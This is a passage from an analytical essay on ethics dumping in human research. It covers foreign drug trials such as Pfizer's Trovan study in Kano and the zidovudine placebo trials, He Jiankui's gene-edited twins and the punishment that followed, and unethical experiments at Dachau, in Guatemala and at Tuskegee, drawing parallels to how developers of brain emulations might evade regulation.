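The other large saving is in recruitment, since a trial cannot finish until it has enough patients. Psychiatric News' *Investigation Finds Little Oversight of Foreign Clinical Trial Sites* gives an average of fewer than 40 participants per site in Western Europe, compared with about 130 in Central and South America. At those averages, a sponsor needs less than a third as many sites there for the same trial.

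Trials often run abroad because the disease is more common there. Ezekiel Emanuel, then head of bioethics at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), thought Glickman and colleagues were too negative. Riska's *Globalisering av klinisk forskning* reports his counterexample, a trial of a vaccine against the virus that causes cervical cancer, which ran in Costa Rica because the disease is common there. But a sponsor that recruits quickly because people have no other way to see a doctor is profiting from their poverty. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the extra speed comes from patients' lack of other care.

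### How much review a sponsor avoids

A company that wants to test an unapproved drug in the United States must first file an application describing the trial. The FDA then has 30 days to stop the trial on safety grounds. A trial that runs entirely abroad needs no such application, and the company can still use the results to seek approval. So the FDA may not learn of some early trials until they are over.

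Thirty days is not much in a programme that takes years. The risk of inspection is also low everywhere, and even an American investigator could reasonably expect never to see an inspector. By moving a site abroad, a sponsor cut its chance of an inspection from about one in 54 to one in 144. The gap was wider once the auditors allowed for differences between trials, with a domestic site 16 times as likely to be inspected as a foreign one.

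Host countries have their own regulators, some of them strict, but those regulators do not have to share their findings with the FDA. American inspectors had not visited any site in 52 of the 72 countries in the audit. One of the 52 was Peru, which had 13,628 subjects, the fourth-largest number of any country.

The American consumer group Public Citizen argues in *The Ethical Implications of the Global Outsourcing of Clinical Research* (2013) that lighter oversight is part of the attraction, describing a business model built on "quicker, less-expensive trials and minimal regulatory oversight". The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Heightened Scrutiny of Foreign Clinical Trials* (2010) notes that the audit found no lapses in how companies ran foreign trials. This is weak reassurance, because the auditors were examining the FDA's work, and the FDA had inspected fewer than 1% of foreign sites.

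An emulation developer, which can send its subjects abroad as files, would gain little from cheap staff or plentiful patients. But by moving, it could gain lighter review and permission to treat its subjects in ways its own country forbids. The most useful comparisons are therefore the cases in which drug companies and research agencies gained those things.

### Trovan in Kano

In 1996 Nigeria had the worst meningitis epidemic in its history, which killed about 12,000 people in six months. Pfizer was developing an antibiotic, trovafloxacin (Trovan), and wanted evidence that it worked against meningitis in children. According to Hetland's *Abdullahi v. Pfizer & the Alien Tort Statute*, the company sent three American doctors to the Infectious Disease Hospital in Kano, where they and four Nigerian colleagues recruited about 200 sick children. The team gave half the children Trovan and half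 ceftriaxone, an approved antibiotic.

Lexchin (2013), in *Economics and industry do not mean ethical conduct in clinical trials*, reports that Pfizer organised the trial in six weeks, when planning would have taken a year or more in the United States. The FDA's 30-day review can account for only one of the at least ten months saved. Pfizer also saved time because the epidemic had filled one hospital with patients, whom a sponsor in a rich country would have had to find a few at a time, and because its team skipped or rushed some steps. The letter granting ethical approval was backdated, and the committee that supposedly issued it did not exist until a year after the trial.

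Pfizer disputes most of the criticism. Its 2007 summary of its legal defence, *Trovan, Kano State Civil Case*, argues that Nigerian law did not require an ethics committee's approval, that federal and state officials had approved the study, and that nurses explained it to parents in Hausa and obtained their oral consent. *Pfizer settles with victims of Nigerian drug trial* (Lenzer, 2011) reports that the families said nobody had told them the drug was experimental, or that the charity Médecins Sans Frontières was offering free, effective treatment at the same hospital.

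Five children died on Trovan and six on ceftriaxone, the standard drug. ABA Journal's *Pfizer Defends Nigerian Drug Tests* gives Pfizer's survival rates as 94.4% for Trovan, 93.8% for ceftriaxone and 90% for the rest of the hospital. These figures make it hard to argue that the trial killed more children than the epidemic would have, but they are poor evidence that Trovan was as good as ceftriaxone. With about 100 children in each group, a difference of one death is compatible with either drug being better by five percentage points or more.

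The comparison had another flaw. After a full first dose of ceftriaxone, the standard drug, the team cut later injections to a third of that amount because the shots were painful. If the lower dose made ceftriaxone less effective, the new drug would look better than it was. Pfizer replied that even the reduced dose was about 620 times the amount needed to kill the bacteria, and that a later study found a smaller total dose effective.

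The FDA approved Trovan only for adults, not for children as Pfizer had wanted, and in 1999 severely restricted its use after finding that it could cause fatal liver damage. European regulators banned it. In 2009 Pfizer settled with Kano State without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay up to $35 million to participants, $30 million for local health projects and $10 million in legal costs. The first four families received $175,000 each in 2011, 15 years after their children died. The families had also sued in the United States, where an appeals court let their case go ahead.

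Pfizer's trial also harmed people outside it. *What Led to the Nigerian Boycott of the Polio Vaccination Campaign?* traces some of the suspicion behind a later boycott of polio vaccine in northern Nigeria to the trial.

Pfizer's Trovan trial in Kano supports the premise that a capable company will run a trial where review is weak and save months by doing so. But the weak review did not make the drug a success, and the liver damage Trovan caused would have limited its use no matter how carefully Pfizer had run the study.

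### The zidovudine trials

The Kano dispute was about consent and approval, but the largest controversy of the 1990s was about control groups in trials whose sponsors were mostly public agencies with no products to sell.

In 1994 a trial in the United States and France showed that zidovudine (AZT) cut mother-to-child transmission of HIV from about 25% to 8%. Women took the drug for months of pregnancy and received it by drip during labour, and their babies took it for six weeks. The regimen cost about $800 per treatment, more than most poor countries could afford, so researchers wanted to know whether a shorter course would work. The CDC, the US public health agency, ran a trial in Bangkok with Thailand's health ministry and Mahidol University. One group of women took AZT tablets only in the last weeks of pregnancy and in labour, while a control group took a placebo.

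In September 1997 Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe of Public Citizen attacked this design in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Public Citizen's *Press Release on Editorial in NEJM on U.S. Double Standard* lists 15 trials they objected to, in countries from Côte d'Ivoire to Thailand. The group had already written to the US health secretary about nine of them that had American funding. Public Citizen's *Letter Concerning Funding of Unethical Trials Which Administer Placebos* estimated that up to 1,002 infants would die from HIV infections that zidovudine could have prevented. The critics noted that women in American trials all had access to the drug.

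The journal's editor, Angell, agreed. In *The Ethics of Clinical Research in Third World Countries*, she compared the justifications to those for the Tuskegee study, in which American government doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to see how the disease developed. The doctors had told themselves that the men would not have got treatment anyway.

Harold Varmus, then head of the NIH, and David Satcher, then head of the CDC, replied in *Ethical complexities of conducting research in developing countries* (1997) that local conditions made the comparison unfair. *Can context justify an ethical double standard for clinical research* quotes the two agencies as saying that care at the trial sites "does not include any HIV prophylactic intervention at all". By this reasoning, a woman on placebo lost nothing she would otherwise have had.

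Another defence was that a health ministry that could never afford the full regimen needed to know whether the short course was better than no treatment. *It is not just about “the trial”* summarises the argument that if researchers had compared the short course with the full regimen, they might have rejected it as less effective, even though it was far better than nothing.

The Wilson Quarterly's *Tuskegee Redux?* reports that the defenders also argued a placebo group would give an answer sooner and so spare more infants. A larger difference between groups takes fewer patients to detect, and halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed. Suppose 19% of infants catch HIV without treatment and 9% with the short course. With the usual thresholds (a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a real effect), a trial needs about 185 women in each group. If the researchers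 instead compare the short course with the full regimen, and want to detect a difference of 12% against 8%, they need about 880 in each group.

The Bangkok trial started in 1996 with about 400 women, and in February 1998 the CDC and the Thai government announced that the short course had cut transmission by 51%. They stopped giving placebos in that trial and in a parallel one in Côte d'Ivoire. Another Thai trial, run with Harvard, gave zidovudine to every woman and compared long courses with shorter ones. *Haematological Safety of Perinatal Zidovudine in Pregnant HIV-1–Infected Women in Thailand* describes the design, which ethics committees in Thailand and at Harvard approved. The trial enrolled 1,437 women from 1997, and its main result was published in 2000. So a trial without an untreated group was possible, but it needed more than three times as many women and took about a year longer.

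Gaining that year in Bangkok meant that roughly 20 infants in the placebo group caught HIV who would probably have escaped it on the short course. The value of the time gained depends on what governments did with the answer. The New York Review of Books put the short course at about $50, which Thailand could afford. South Africa supplied 52% of the subjects for further positive results, but Public Citizen's *Letter in Medical Journal of Australia on Perinatal HIV Transmission Prevention Trials* complains that the South African government would not fund even a pilot programme.

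The sponsors ran these trials in poor countries because the research question arose there, not to escape rules and beat a competitor. But they used a faster design that they could not have used at home. An enhancement experiment would not save time this way, because the altered copies bear the risk and the comparison group is an unaltered copy, which is not harmed by being left alone.

### Surfaxin

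A few years later, an American company tried to use the argument from local conditions for a commercial drug. Premature babies often lack surfactant, the substance that stops the lungs from collapsing, and doctors in rich countries had been giving them replacements since around 1990. Discovery Laboratories, a small Pennsylvania firm, proposed testing its new synthetic surfactant, Surfaxin, on about 650 premature infants with breathing failure in Latin American hospitals that mostly could not afford surfactant. Half would receive Surfaxin and half a sham treatment.

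No American hospital could have run this trial, because it meant withholding a treatment known to save lives. Knowing this, FDA staff met in January 2001 to discuss whether such placebo trials might be acceptable in developing countries. The company planned to improve intensive care for every infant in the study, and Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, argued that all of them would be better off than without the trial. He may well have been right. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge this kind of argument but answer that it still relies on a double standard. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, the world medical profession's code for research on people, an untreated group is acceptable only if going untreated doesn't put its members at risk of serious or irreversible harm, as it plainly does for infants with failing lungs.

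After Public Citizen made the plan public in February 2001, the company dropped the placebo and instead compared Surfaxin with existing surfactants in nearly 1,300 infants, about twice the planned number. The FDA approved the drug in 2012, after long delays due in large part to manufacturing.

In this case the weaker standard offered a commercial gain, since the trial would have needed roughly half as many patients. The company abandoned the plan within months after it became known, because it needed the approval of an American regulator that answers to the American public. A firm that sold nothing in the United States would have had less reason to do so.

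The FDA's role in the case was ambiguous. A placebo comparison gives the clearest proof that a drug works, so a regulator that wants strong evidence can push companies towards trials it would never allow at home.

### India loosens its rules, then tightens them

India's experience fits the race-to-the-bottom argument. The New Economy's *Medical research is conducted in developing countries to avoid ethics legislation* reports that the government relaxed its rules in 2005 to strengthen the country's position in the global drug industry. Companies were already interested in its low costs and its large, varied population. Scandals followed, and in 2012 a BBC investigation found that an American firm, Biogen Idec, had enrolled women from the lowest caste in a trial of a heart drug without their consent. Some could not read the documents. Denny John, a researcher in Delhi, said that companies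 paid for the studies while local hospitals did the recruiting, and that the national ethics committee could not monitor what happened locally.

India then reversed course after health activists petitioned the Supreme Court, which told the government to tighten control of trials. New rules in early 2013 made sponsors pay for injuries and deaths in trials, at first even when patients got worse because the drug did not work. Later that year the government required investigators to film patients giving consent. The NIH, a careful sponsor, suspended about 40 trials over the compensation rules.

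The regulator approved about 500 trials in 2010, about 260 in 2012 and about 100 in 2013. More than half of the fall came before the new rules, while a parliamentary committee and the press were attacking the regulator and officials were slowing approvals. Companies avoiding ethical requirements can't explain the whole drop, because many were facing stalled approvals and a liability that nobody could estimate.

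The government narrowed the compensation rules over the next few years and replaced them in 2019. The new rules kept compensation for injuries and oversight by registered ethics committees, but gave officials deadlines of 90 working days for most drugs and 30 for drugs that Indian companies had discovered. Approvals recovered only partly from their low point. India has more than a sixth of the world's people but still hosts only a few per cent of its trials.

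Sponsors left India when it tightened its rules, and some came back when the rules became predictable, although the main protections stayed. The approval figures do not show where the trials went instead. If most moved to countries with weaker protection, India's example would support the argument that restraint gives the lead to the least careful developers, but if most went to Eastern Europe or China for faster decisions, it would show only that countries lose research when approvals are slow.

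India's race to the bottom ended partly because Indian journalists, activists and judges objected to what was happening to Indian patients. A country that hosted foreign emulations would have no similar domestic opposition unless its citizens came to care about the emulations.

### What the regulator at the end would accept

Wherever a company ran its trials, it usually wanted to sell the drug in the United States, Europe or Japan, so it needed data that regulators there would believe. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, the FDA accepts foreign results only if the trial followed good clinical practice, an international standard for conducting and recording trials, and the sponsor can show that an independent committee oversaw it. The FDA can reject data from a patient, a site or a whole trial. *Foreign Clinical Trials Under Scrutiny*, in Applied Clinical Trials, reports that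 FDA deputy commissioner Murray Lumpkin stressed at a 2010 industry meeting that the sponsor must also show that the results predict how the drug will work in American patients.

The FDA used this power in 2022 when it declined to approve sintilimab, a lung cancer drug that Eli Lilly had licensed from a Chinese partner. The companies had tested it only in China, and against chemotherapy alone when American patients were already getting something better. The trial was cheaper and faster, but without approval the companies could not sell the drug in the United States.

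This limited how far standards could fall, but it protected the quality of data better than the treatment of subjects. A regulator that depends on data has good reason to care about false records, missing patients and weak comparison drugs. It has less reason to check whether anyone explained the consent form, because researchers can treat subjects badly and still get a reliable answer. The zidovudine trials gave excellent data. Enforcement was also weak. FDA reviewers relied mainly on sponsors' own statements that they had followed the rules, and the backdated letter in Kano shows that documents can be falsified.

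Even this partial check depends on the company needing permission to sell, which an emulation developer might not need. If an altered emulation reasons better than the original, a customer can see that by giving it a problem, without any record of how many variants the developer ran or what happened to them. The same check would apply to emulations only if the countries with the most valuable markets refused to let an emulation work there without such a record.

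## He Jiankui's gene-edited babies and the sanctions that followed

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, broke a limit that scientists in nearly every country accepted, whereas drug companies that moved trials abroad were mostly looking for a country whose rules allowed what they wanted to do. Chinese researchers had edited human embryos in the laboratory in 2015, and the organisers of an international summit that year said nobody should yet start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In November 2018, He Jiankui announced that a woman had given birth to twin girls from embryos he had edited. Nobody else was close to doing the same, so if breaking a shared limit wins a lead, he should have had one.

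### The experiment

He Jiankui targeted the gene CCR5 with CRISPR-Cas9, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point and leaves the cell to repair the break. CCR5 carries the instructions for a protein that HIV uses to enter white blood cells. Some people, nearly all of European descent, inherit a version of the gene called delta 32, which is missing 32 DNA letters. Two copies protect a person from most strains of the virus, and he said he wanted to give children the same protection.

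The director of an AIDS support network helped He Jiankui find eight couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. One couple dropped out. By He's own account, his team edited 16 of 22 embryos and transferred 11 of them in six attempts before one woman became pregnant with the twins, whom he called Lulu and Nana. A second woman later gave birth to a third edited child.

The twins did not need editing to be born without HIV, because clinics can wash the virus out of a man's semen before fertilisation, and He Jiankui's team did so. The edit could only have helped if the girls were exposed to the virus later in life, and most people can avoid it by simpler means. Wang and Yang (2019), in *Gene-edited babies*, add that the edit could do harm. Mice without the gene are more prone to several other viral infections, and researchers have never found a Chinese person with two copies of delta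 32, so the effects in that population are hard to predict.

The couples may have agreed because they had little choice. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, and the trial offered it free. Commenting on excerpts from the unpublished manuscript in MIT Technology Review's *China's CRISPR babies* (2019), the American fertility doctor Jeanne O'Brien asked whether the twins' parents were free from undue coercion. The 23-page consent form called the experiment an AIDS vaccine project. Couples who withdrew after the embryo transfer had to repay the cost of their treatment.

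To get around the ban, He Jiankui reportedly had other men take the fathers' HIV tests, so the fertility doctors may not have known that the fathers had HIV. The hospital named on his forged ethics approval denied approving anything. He entered the trial in China's public register on 8 November 2018, after the twins were born.

At least half a dozen scientists in the United States knew something of He Jiankui's plans. Michael Deem of Rice University, his former supervisor, was the only foreign author on the manuscript, though Deem's lawyer said Deem never agreed to submit it. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He Jiankui's companies, learned of the twins early on, and He Jiankui wrote to him, "I won't tell people you know what is happening here." Rudolf Jaenisch of MIT heard about the idea before any pregnancy and called it "nuts", and Mark DeWitt of the University of California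 has said he warned against it. None of them publicly warned about the work, and no rule required them to.

### What he had to show for it

Neither twin has the delta 32 mutation. In Lulu, one copy of CCR5 is intact and the other lacks 15 letters. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so this loss removes five amino acids from the protein and leaves the rest unchanged. The shortened protein may still let HIV in. Both of Nana's copies changed, probably enough to disable the gene, but nobody had studied the effects of those particular changes. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing scientist at Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review that the team could have made the same edits in laboratory cells and exposed them to HIV before starting a pregnancy. The team instead planned to test the girls' blood after they were born.

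A second fault was mosaicism, in which CRISPR edits only some of an embryo's cells or edits them differently. Clinics test an embryo by removing a few cells, which cannot show how the rest were edited. Wang and Yang note that 12 of the 19 embryos the team tested still contained an unedited copy of the gene. Kiran Musunuru of the University of Pennsylvania saw signs of mosaicism in the twins' own data, which the manuscript does not mention. He Jiankui had seen the same problem in animal embryos and went ahead anyway.

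The biologist Matthew Cobb said on the podcast *Distillations* that He Jiankui thought he would win the Nobel Prize. MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019) traces what happened to his manuscript. He submitted it to *Nature*, which requires authors to register clinical trials publicly, so he registered his trial. A reporter found the entry and broke the story on 25 November 2018. *Nature* cancelled its review the next day, after his university said it had known nothing of the work. The preprint server bioRxiv warned that it might refuse anything illegal or unethical. The medical journal *JAMA* sent the paper to 11 reviewers, about three times the usual number. One of them, George Church of Harvard, says the journal rejected it in January 2019. By then, according to an insider, the authorities had seized He Jiankui's laboratory and data.

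He Jiankui was exposed because he wanted recognition. A brain emulation developer that wants a better product but no credit for its methods would have no reason to register its research.

The experiment showed that an edited embryo can develop into a living child, although no independent scientist has published an examination of the children. It did not show whether they resist HIV or carry unintended edits elsewhere in their DNA. He Jiankui has said they are healthy. The team had planned to monitor the twins for 18 years, but its members scattered.

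Researchers who started no pregnancies have since learned much more about editing embryos. IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026) summarises a Columbia University study that compared two ways of editing embryos and appeared in the journal that had dropped He Jiankui's paper. Early embryos repair breaks through both strands of DNA, the kind He Jiankui made, much less reliably than nicks in a single strand. Base editing, a newer technique that makes only a nick, proved considerably more precise. *Base Editing Rewrites Embryo Genomes Precisely* (Palmgren, 2026) reports that mosaicism and stray edits remain. British researchers used the same technique to show that embryos need a gene called NANOG to form the future body, according to Newcastle University's *Base editing reveals role of master gene* (2026). He Jiankui was the first to bring edited embryos to birth,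 but careful laboratories now have the better method.

Careless enhancement experiments on emulations might not fail in the same way. He Jiankui would have had to wait years to see how a child turned out, and he could not try hundreds of versions. A team altering an emulation could test some variants within an hour and restart from the saved file. His case is good evidence that skipping the preliminary work can leave a developer with nothing useful, but it applies less well where failures show up quickly.

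### Punishment at home, inquiries abroad

China's government could have protected He Jiankui, and state media at first hailed the gene-edited twins as a national success, but then deleted the report. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* reports that more than 100 Chinese scientists signed a statement condemning the trial within a day of the announcement. His university dismissed him in January 2019.

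On 30 December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two embryologists who had worked with him also pleaded guilty. Zhang Renli received two years in prison and a fine of 1 million yuan, and Qin Jinzhou received a suspended sentence of 18 months and a fine of 500,000 yuan. The authorities also banned all three for life from assisted reproduction and from applying for public research money.

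The charge was practising medicine without a licence. Zou, Li and Tao (2025), in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, explain that Chinese guidelines had forbidden this kind of experiment since 2003 but specified no charge or sentence for breaking them. Prosecutors could bring the licensing charge because none of the three defendants was a licensed doctor. A licensed doctor might have received a much lighter punishment for the same experiment.

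China then closed that gap. The Civil Code of 2020 included an article on research involving human genes and embryos. An amendment to the criminal law, in force since March 2021, made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, with up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases. Broader rules on ethics review followed in 2023. National guidelines of July 2024 call any clinical research on heritable editing irresponsible for now, but describe conditions under which officials could consider it. Zou and colleagues find these guidelines more supportive of innovation than earlier policy.

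The new rules still work only if someone discovers what researchers have done. In 2025 a six-year-old girl died after receiving an experimental gene therapy in Shanghai for a condition that did not threaten her life. The edit was not heritable, so the ban on edited embryos did not apply. McCarthy (2026) reported in July, in *Girl's undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags*, that the medical school was investigating the death, which had still not been disclosed. The scientist responsible was not fired until November, according to CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing*.

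The foreigners' involvement, the only part of the case that might count as ethics dumping, drew the lightest penalties. Stanford investigated three of its faculty and cleared them in April 2019. Rice opened an inquiry into Deem but had announced no findings a year later, and he left the university in 2020. Mello resigned as an adviser to He Jiankui's company. No court outside China punished anyone.

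He Jiankui left prison in 2022. NPR's *His baby gene editing shocked ethicists. Now he's in the lab again* (2023) found him in a mostly empty shared office on the outskirts of Beijing. WIRED's *BABY MAKER* reports that he has worked on a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease, but has not shared any results, and that he now talks about editing embryos to prevent Alzheimer's disease. Under the amended law, he would risk a second prison sentence if he implanted such an embryo in China.

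### Companies look for a permissive country

No company announced plans to do what he had done until more than six years after the twins' birth, when several did so within a few months. Michigan Public (2025) carried an interview with the first company to do so openly, and a bioethicist's explanation that people with money and daring had teamed up with people who hoped to improve their children.

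Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) surveys these firms. Manhattan Genomics, whose co-founder Cathy Tie was once married to He Jiankui, closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders. Tie then started Origin Genomics, which promised to work only in the United States and under independent ethics review. Stein (2026) reports in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that the company was testing its methods on cells in New York by September.

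Nobody in the United States can legally start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, because since 2015 Congress has attached a rider to its spending bills that stops the FDA from considering any trial of edited embryos. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* (2026) reports that Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which give patients access to unapproved treatments, as a way around the federal ban.

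Other firms have looked abroad. Preventive, based in San Francisco, raised about $30 million from investors including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The Wall Street Journal's *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned* reported in November 2025 that executives had privately said they had found an interested couple with a genetic disease. In KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies*, one of the reporters said the company was considering the United Arab Emirates and described embryo editing as legal there. Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, called the claim about the couple inaccurate and said the company would not produce a baby until research showed the method was safe.

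Bootstrap Bio, which advertises an interest in genes for intelligence, has talked of running trials on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated economic zone in Honduras. Max Berry, co-founder of Nucleostream, told a 2025 conference in Berkeley that a well-funded team could probably implant edited embryos in a foreign country within 12 to 24 months. An American company that implanted embryos abroad because the United States forbids it would be a much clearer case of ethics dumping.

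A company may have trouble finding a country that clearly allows pregnancies with edited embryos. A 2020 survey of 96 countries, which Zou and colleagues cite, found none that permitted them and 70 with clear policies against them. A company would look first at the other 26. South Africa attracted attention in May 2024, when its health department issued research guidelines that Zou and colleagues consider more encouraging than those of other countries. South African lawyers disagree about whether an existing statute forbids the practice.

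Patents restrict heritable editing wherever the clinic is. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts, which licenses several of the best editing tools, told Undark that its written licences prohibit any use for heritable changes in humans. A company that ignored this in a permissive country could be sued if it later did business where the patents apply.

In May 2025 three professional societies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. They estimated that understanding the risks would "take much more than a decade". That same year Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who now advises Preventive, estimated that the technology would be ready in three to five years. Because expert estimates differ this much, a company that wants to move quickly can find one that supports its plans.

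### Deterred, or waiting for a better tool

Nobody has announced another gene-edited baby since He Jiankui's three. His punishment might explain this, or the technique might not have been good enough.

Henry Greely, a Stanford law professor who wrote a book on the case, said in the Financial Times article *Jailed for gene-editing, a notorious scientist is not done yet* (2026) that "hundreds, if not thousands, of scientists" could have done He Jiankui's experiment with enough money and stupidity. There was also demand for embryo editing. Soon after the announcement, a fertility clinic in Dubai asked He Jiankui for training in the technique. He had reportedly been planning a medical tourism business for edited babies with John Zhang, who runs a large fertility clinic in New York. He Jiankui's arrest and imprisonment ended any such plan.

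Some scientists do seem to be afraid. A journalist whose column the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces has heard from researchers who privately favour editing embryos but are mostly too timid to say so, and presumes they have He Jiankui's fate in mind. Regulators have held others back. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov proposed editing embryos for couples who would otherwise have deaf children, but the Russian authorities never approved the plan and he has not gone ahead.

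A rough calculation also suggests that something changed. One person broke the limit in the three and a half years after scientists first edited a human embryo. At that rate, about two more would have done so on average in the eight years since, with roughly a one in ten chance of none. But a rate estimated from a single event is unreliable, and a clinic might have kept a birth secret.

The technique's faults support the other explanation. The organisers of the 2023 international summit said nobody had yet established that heritable editing was safe or effective, and the Columbia results suggest they were right about the tool He Jiankui used. The timing of the revival also fits. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who edited embryos at Oregon Health & Science University, told Undark that in six years he had seen no sign of anyone pushing the work towards the clinic until several companies appeared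 in 2025. By then better tools existed, while penalties in China were harsher than in 2018. But wealthy investors had also arrived by 2025, and some observers expected the Trump administration to relax American rules.

He Jiankui knew about mosaicism and went ahead anyway, so the technique's faults explain why cautious scientists waited but not why no reckless one repeated the experiment. The most likely reason is that he went to prison and got no recognition for being first, though people like him may also just be rare.

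His breach also affected researchers who had kept to the limit. Days after his announcement, the organisers of the 2018 summit still said it was time to define a responsible path towards clinical trials. A few months later, prominent gene-editing scientists called in *Nature* for a moratorium. *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy* names the scandal as a major cause of the current hesitancy about heritable editing. Laboratory work on embryos was less affected and has since become more accepted in many countries. So other researchers became more cautious about clinical use instead of lowering their standards to his.

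A Chinese prison sentence may not worry a San Francisco company that can choose where to operate. The firms that looked to the Emirates and Honduras seem to take the law seriously enough to avoid it by working elsewhere, which suggests that a ban works mainly in the countries that have one. If one of these firms produces a gene-edited baby abroad, its home country's response will test deterrence better than the last eight years have, because the firm will have money, a better editing tool and a host government's permission.

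The rewards for breaking the limit have also been small so far. Couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually have their embryos screened and choose a healthy one. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders, described by Undark, estimated that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States could benefit from editing because every embryo would otherwise inherit the disease. Berry concluded that heritable editing is useful only for enhancement, and nobody yet knows how to edit an embryo for intelligence. A developer that made emulations more able would have something valuable that customers could not get any other way, so a penalty that deterred He Jiankui's imitators might not deter that developer.

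## Whether unethical experiments on people have produced good science

Ignoring ethical limits gives a developer an advantage only if its experiments work. He Jiankui's experiments mostly failed, but they involved only one scientist and one technique. Doctors and governments carried out unethical experiments on many thousands of people in the twentieth century, and other scientists have had decades to judge the results.

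Those judgements often mix up separate questions. One is whether a result is valid, meaning that the experiment showed what the experimenters said it did. Another is whether researchers could have found the same result by acceptable means. A third is whether it is right to use the result, which people may dispute whatever its quality. A careless developer can benefit from any valid result, but it gains most over a careful rival when no acceptable method would produce that result.

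### Freezing prisoners at Dachau

In 1942 the German air force wanted to know how to save airmen who came down in cold seas. Doctors at the Dachau concentration camp put prisoners in tanks of ice water, recorded how their bodies cooled, and tried different ways of warming them. *Mengele Medicus*, an article on doctors under the Nazis, names Sigmund Rascher as the man who ran the experiments. A prisoner who had worked as his assistant testified at Nuremberg that the doctors used 280 to 300 people and that 80 to 90 of them died.

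Leo Alexander, a US Army doctor and the first American to study the results, wrote in 1945 that the final report met every standard of accurate observation and that American rescue services should immediately adopt its method of rapid rewarming in hot water. According to the American science programme NOVA, Alexander later decided the results were undependable, while the hypothermia researchers Robert Pozos and John Hayward have called them useful.

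The surgeon Robert Berger reexamined the original report in *Nazi Science* (1990) and found "critical shortcomings in scientific content and credibility". The doctors had no orderly plan, the figures contradicted one another, and there were signs that Rascher had falsified some of the data. The prisoners were also poor substitutes for airmen, since hungry people lose heat faster than well-fed ones.

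Researchers can cool volunteers by a degree or two and study people rescued from cold water, but they cannot ethically cool anyone to the point of death, so people are still tempted to use the Dachau figures. The lack of another source does not make those figures trustworthy, though, and a rescue service that relied on a false survival time might call off a search too early.

### The same doctors in Indiana and Guatemala

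*Ethically Impossible* (2011), by the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues, describes two versions of much the same US Public Health Service project, one with ethical limits and one almost without them.

The first took place in 1943 and 1944 at the federal prison in Terre Haute, Indiana. Doctors who wanted a better way to prevent gonorrhoea in soldiers planned to infect prisoners and test treatments on them. The planners insisted on volunteers, drafted a consent form that explained the risks partly in slang, and excluded psychiatric patients because such patients could not consent. The team stopped because it could not infect the volunteers reliably enough to test the treatments, and it reported the work in a medical journal in 1946.

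One of the Terre Haute doctors, John Cutler, then led a project in Guatemala from July 1946 to December 1948. His team exposed 1,308 prisoners, soldiers and psychiatric patients to syphilis, gonorrhoea or chancroid, another sexually transmitted infection. The commission found no evidence that anyone consented, and the records show treatment for only 678 people. Yee reports in *Bioethics commission rules Guatemalan STD research unethical* that investigators found evidence of 83 deaths but could not determine how many the experiments had caused.

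Cutler's team had far more subjects than at Terre Haute and almost complete freedom, but its science was worse. The commission judged that the doctors had designed individual experiments haphazardly. They infected people by methods that their own supervisors warned would not stand up to scrutiny, and they altered or left out data in summary reports.

In April 1947 the *New York Times* reported that penicillin given within a few days of exposure prevented syphilis in rabbits. Its science editor wrote that testing this on people by infecting them was "ethically impossible". Cutler was already planning to do that, and he wrote to his superior, John Mahoney, that they should tell as few people as possible. When a colleague wanted a group of leading scientists to advise on the study, Mahoney replied that he had never believed in such groups.

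Cutler wrote up the Guatemalan infection experiments in the 1950s, but he marked his gonorrhoea report secret and never published the results. The experiments added almost nothing to medicine. Later researchers lawfully answered the experiments' main question, how well preventive antibiotics work against syphilis, by treating people whose partners already had the disease.

This one comparison supports only limited conclusions, because neither project found a new way to prevent infection. But the Terre Haute team at least discovered its problem early and told other doctors about it.

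### Forty years at Tuskegee

In 1932 the Public Health Service began observing about 400 Black men with latent (symptomless) syphilis in Macon County, Alabama, and about 200 uninfected men for comparison. It did not tell the infected men that they were in an experiment. *Racism and Research* (Brandt, 1978) uses the doctors' letters to show that they presented even a painful diagnostic spinal tap as a "special treatment". The study was meant to last six months but continued until a newspaper exposed it in 1972.

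Unlike Cutler, the Tuskegee doctors published their results, in papers that came out every four to six years and reported large effects. In 1936 only 16% of the infected men showed no sign of illness, compared with 61% of the uninfected men. According to a paper ten years later, syphilis had cut the infected men's life expectancy by about 20%.

These figures are less reliable than they look, because the two groups did not stay separate. The Tuskegee Syphilis Study Ad Hoc Advisory Panel's *Report on Charge I* (1973), the official inquiry, found that about a quarter of the "untreated" men had received some treatment by 1946. By 1968–1970, all but one of the originally untreated men whom the doctors examined had. When men in the healthy group caught syphilis, the doctors moved them into the infected group. The panel also found no written plan and no evidence that the doctors had used the same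 standards over the years. It called the long-term study "scientifically unsound".

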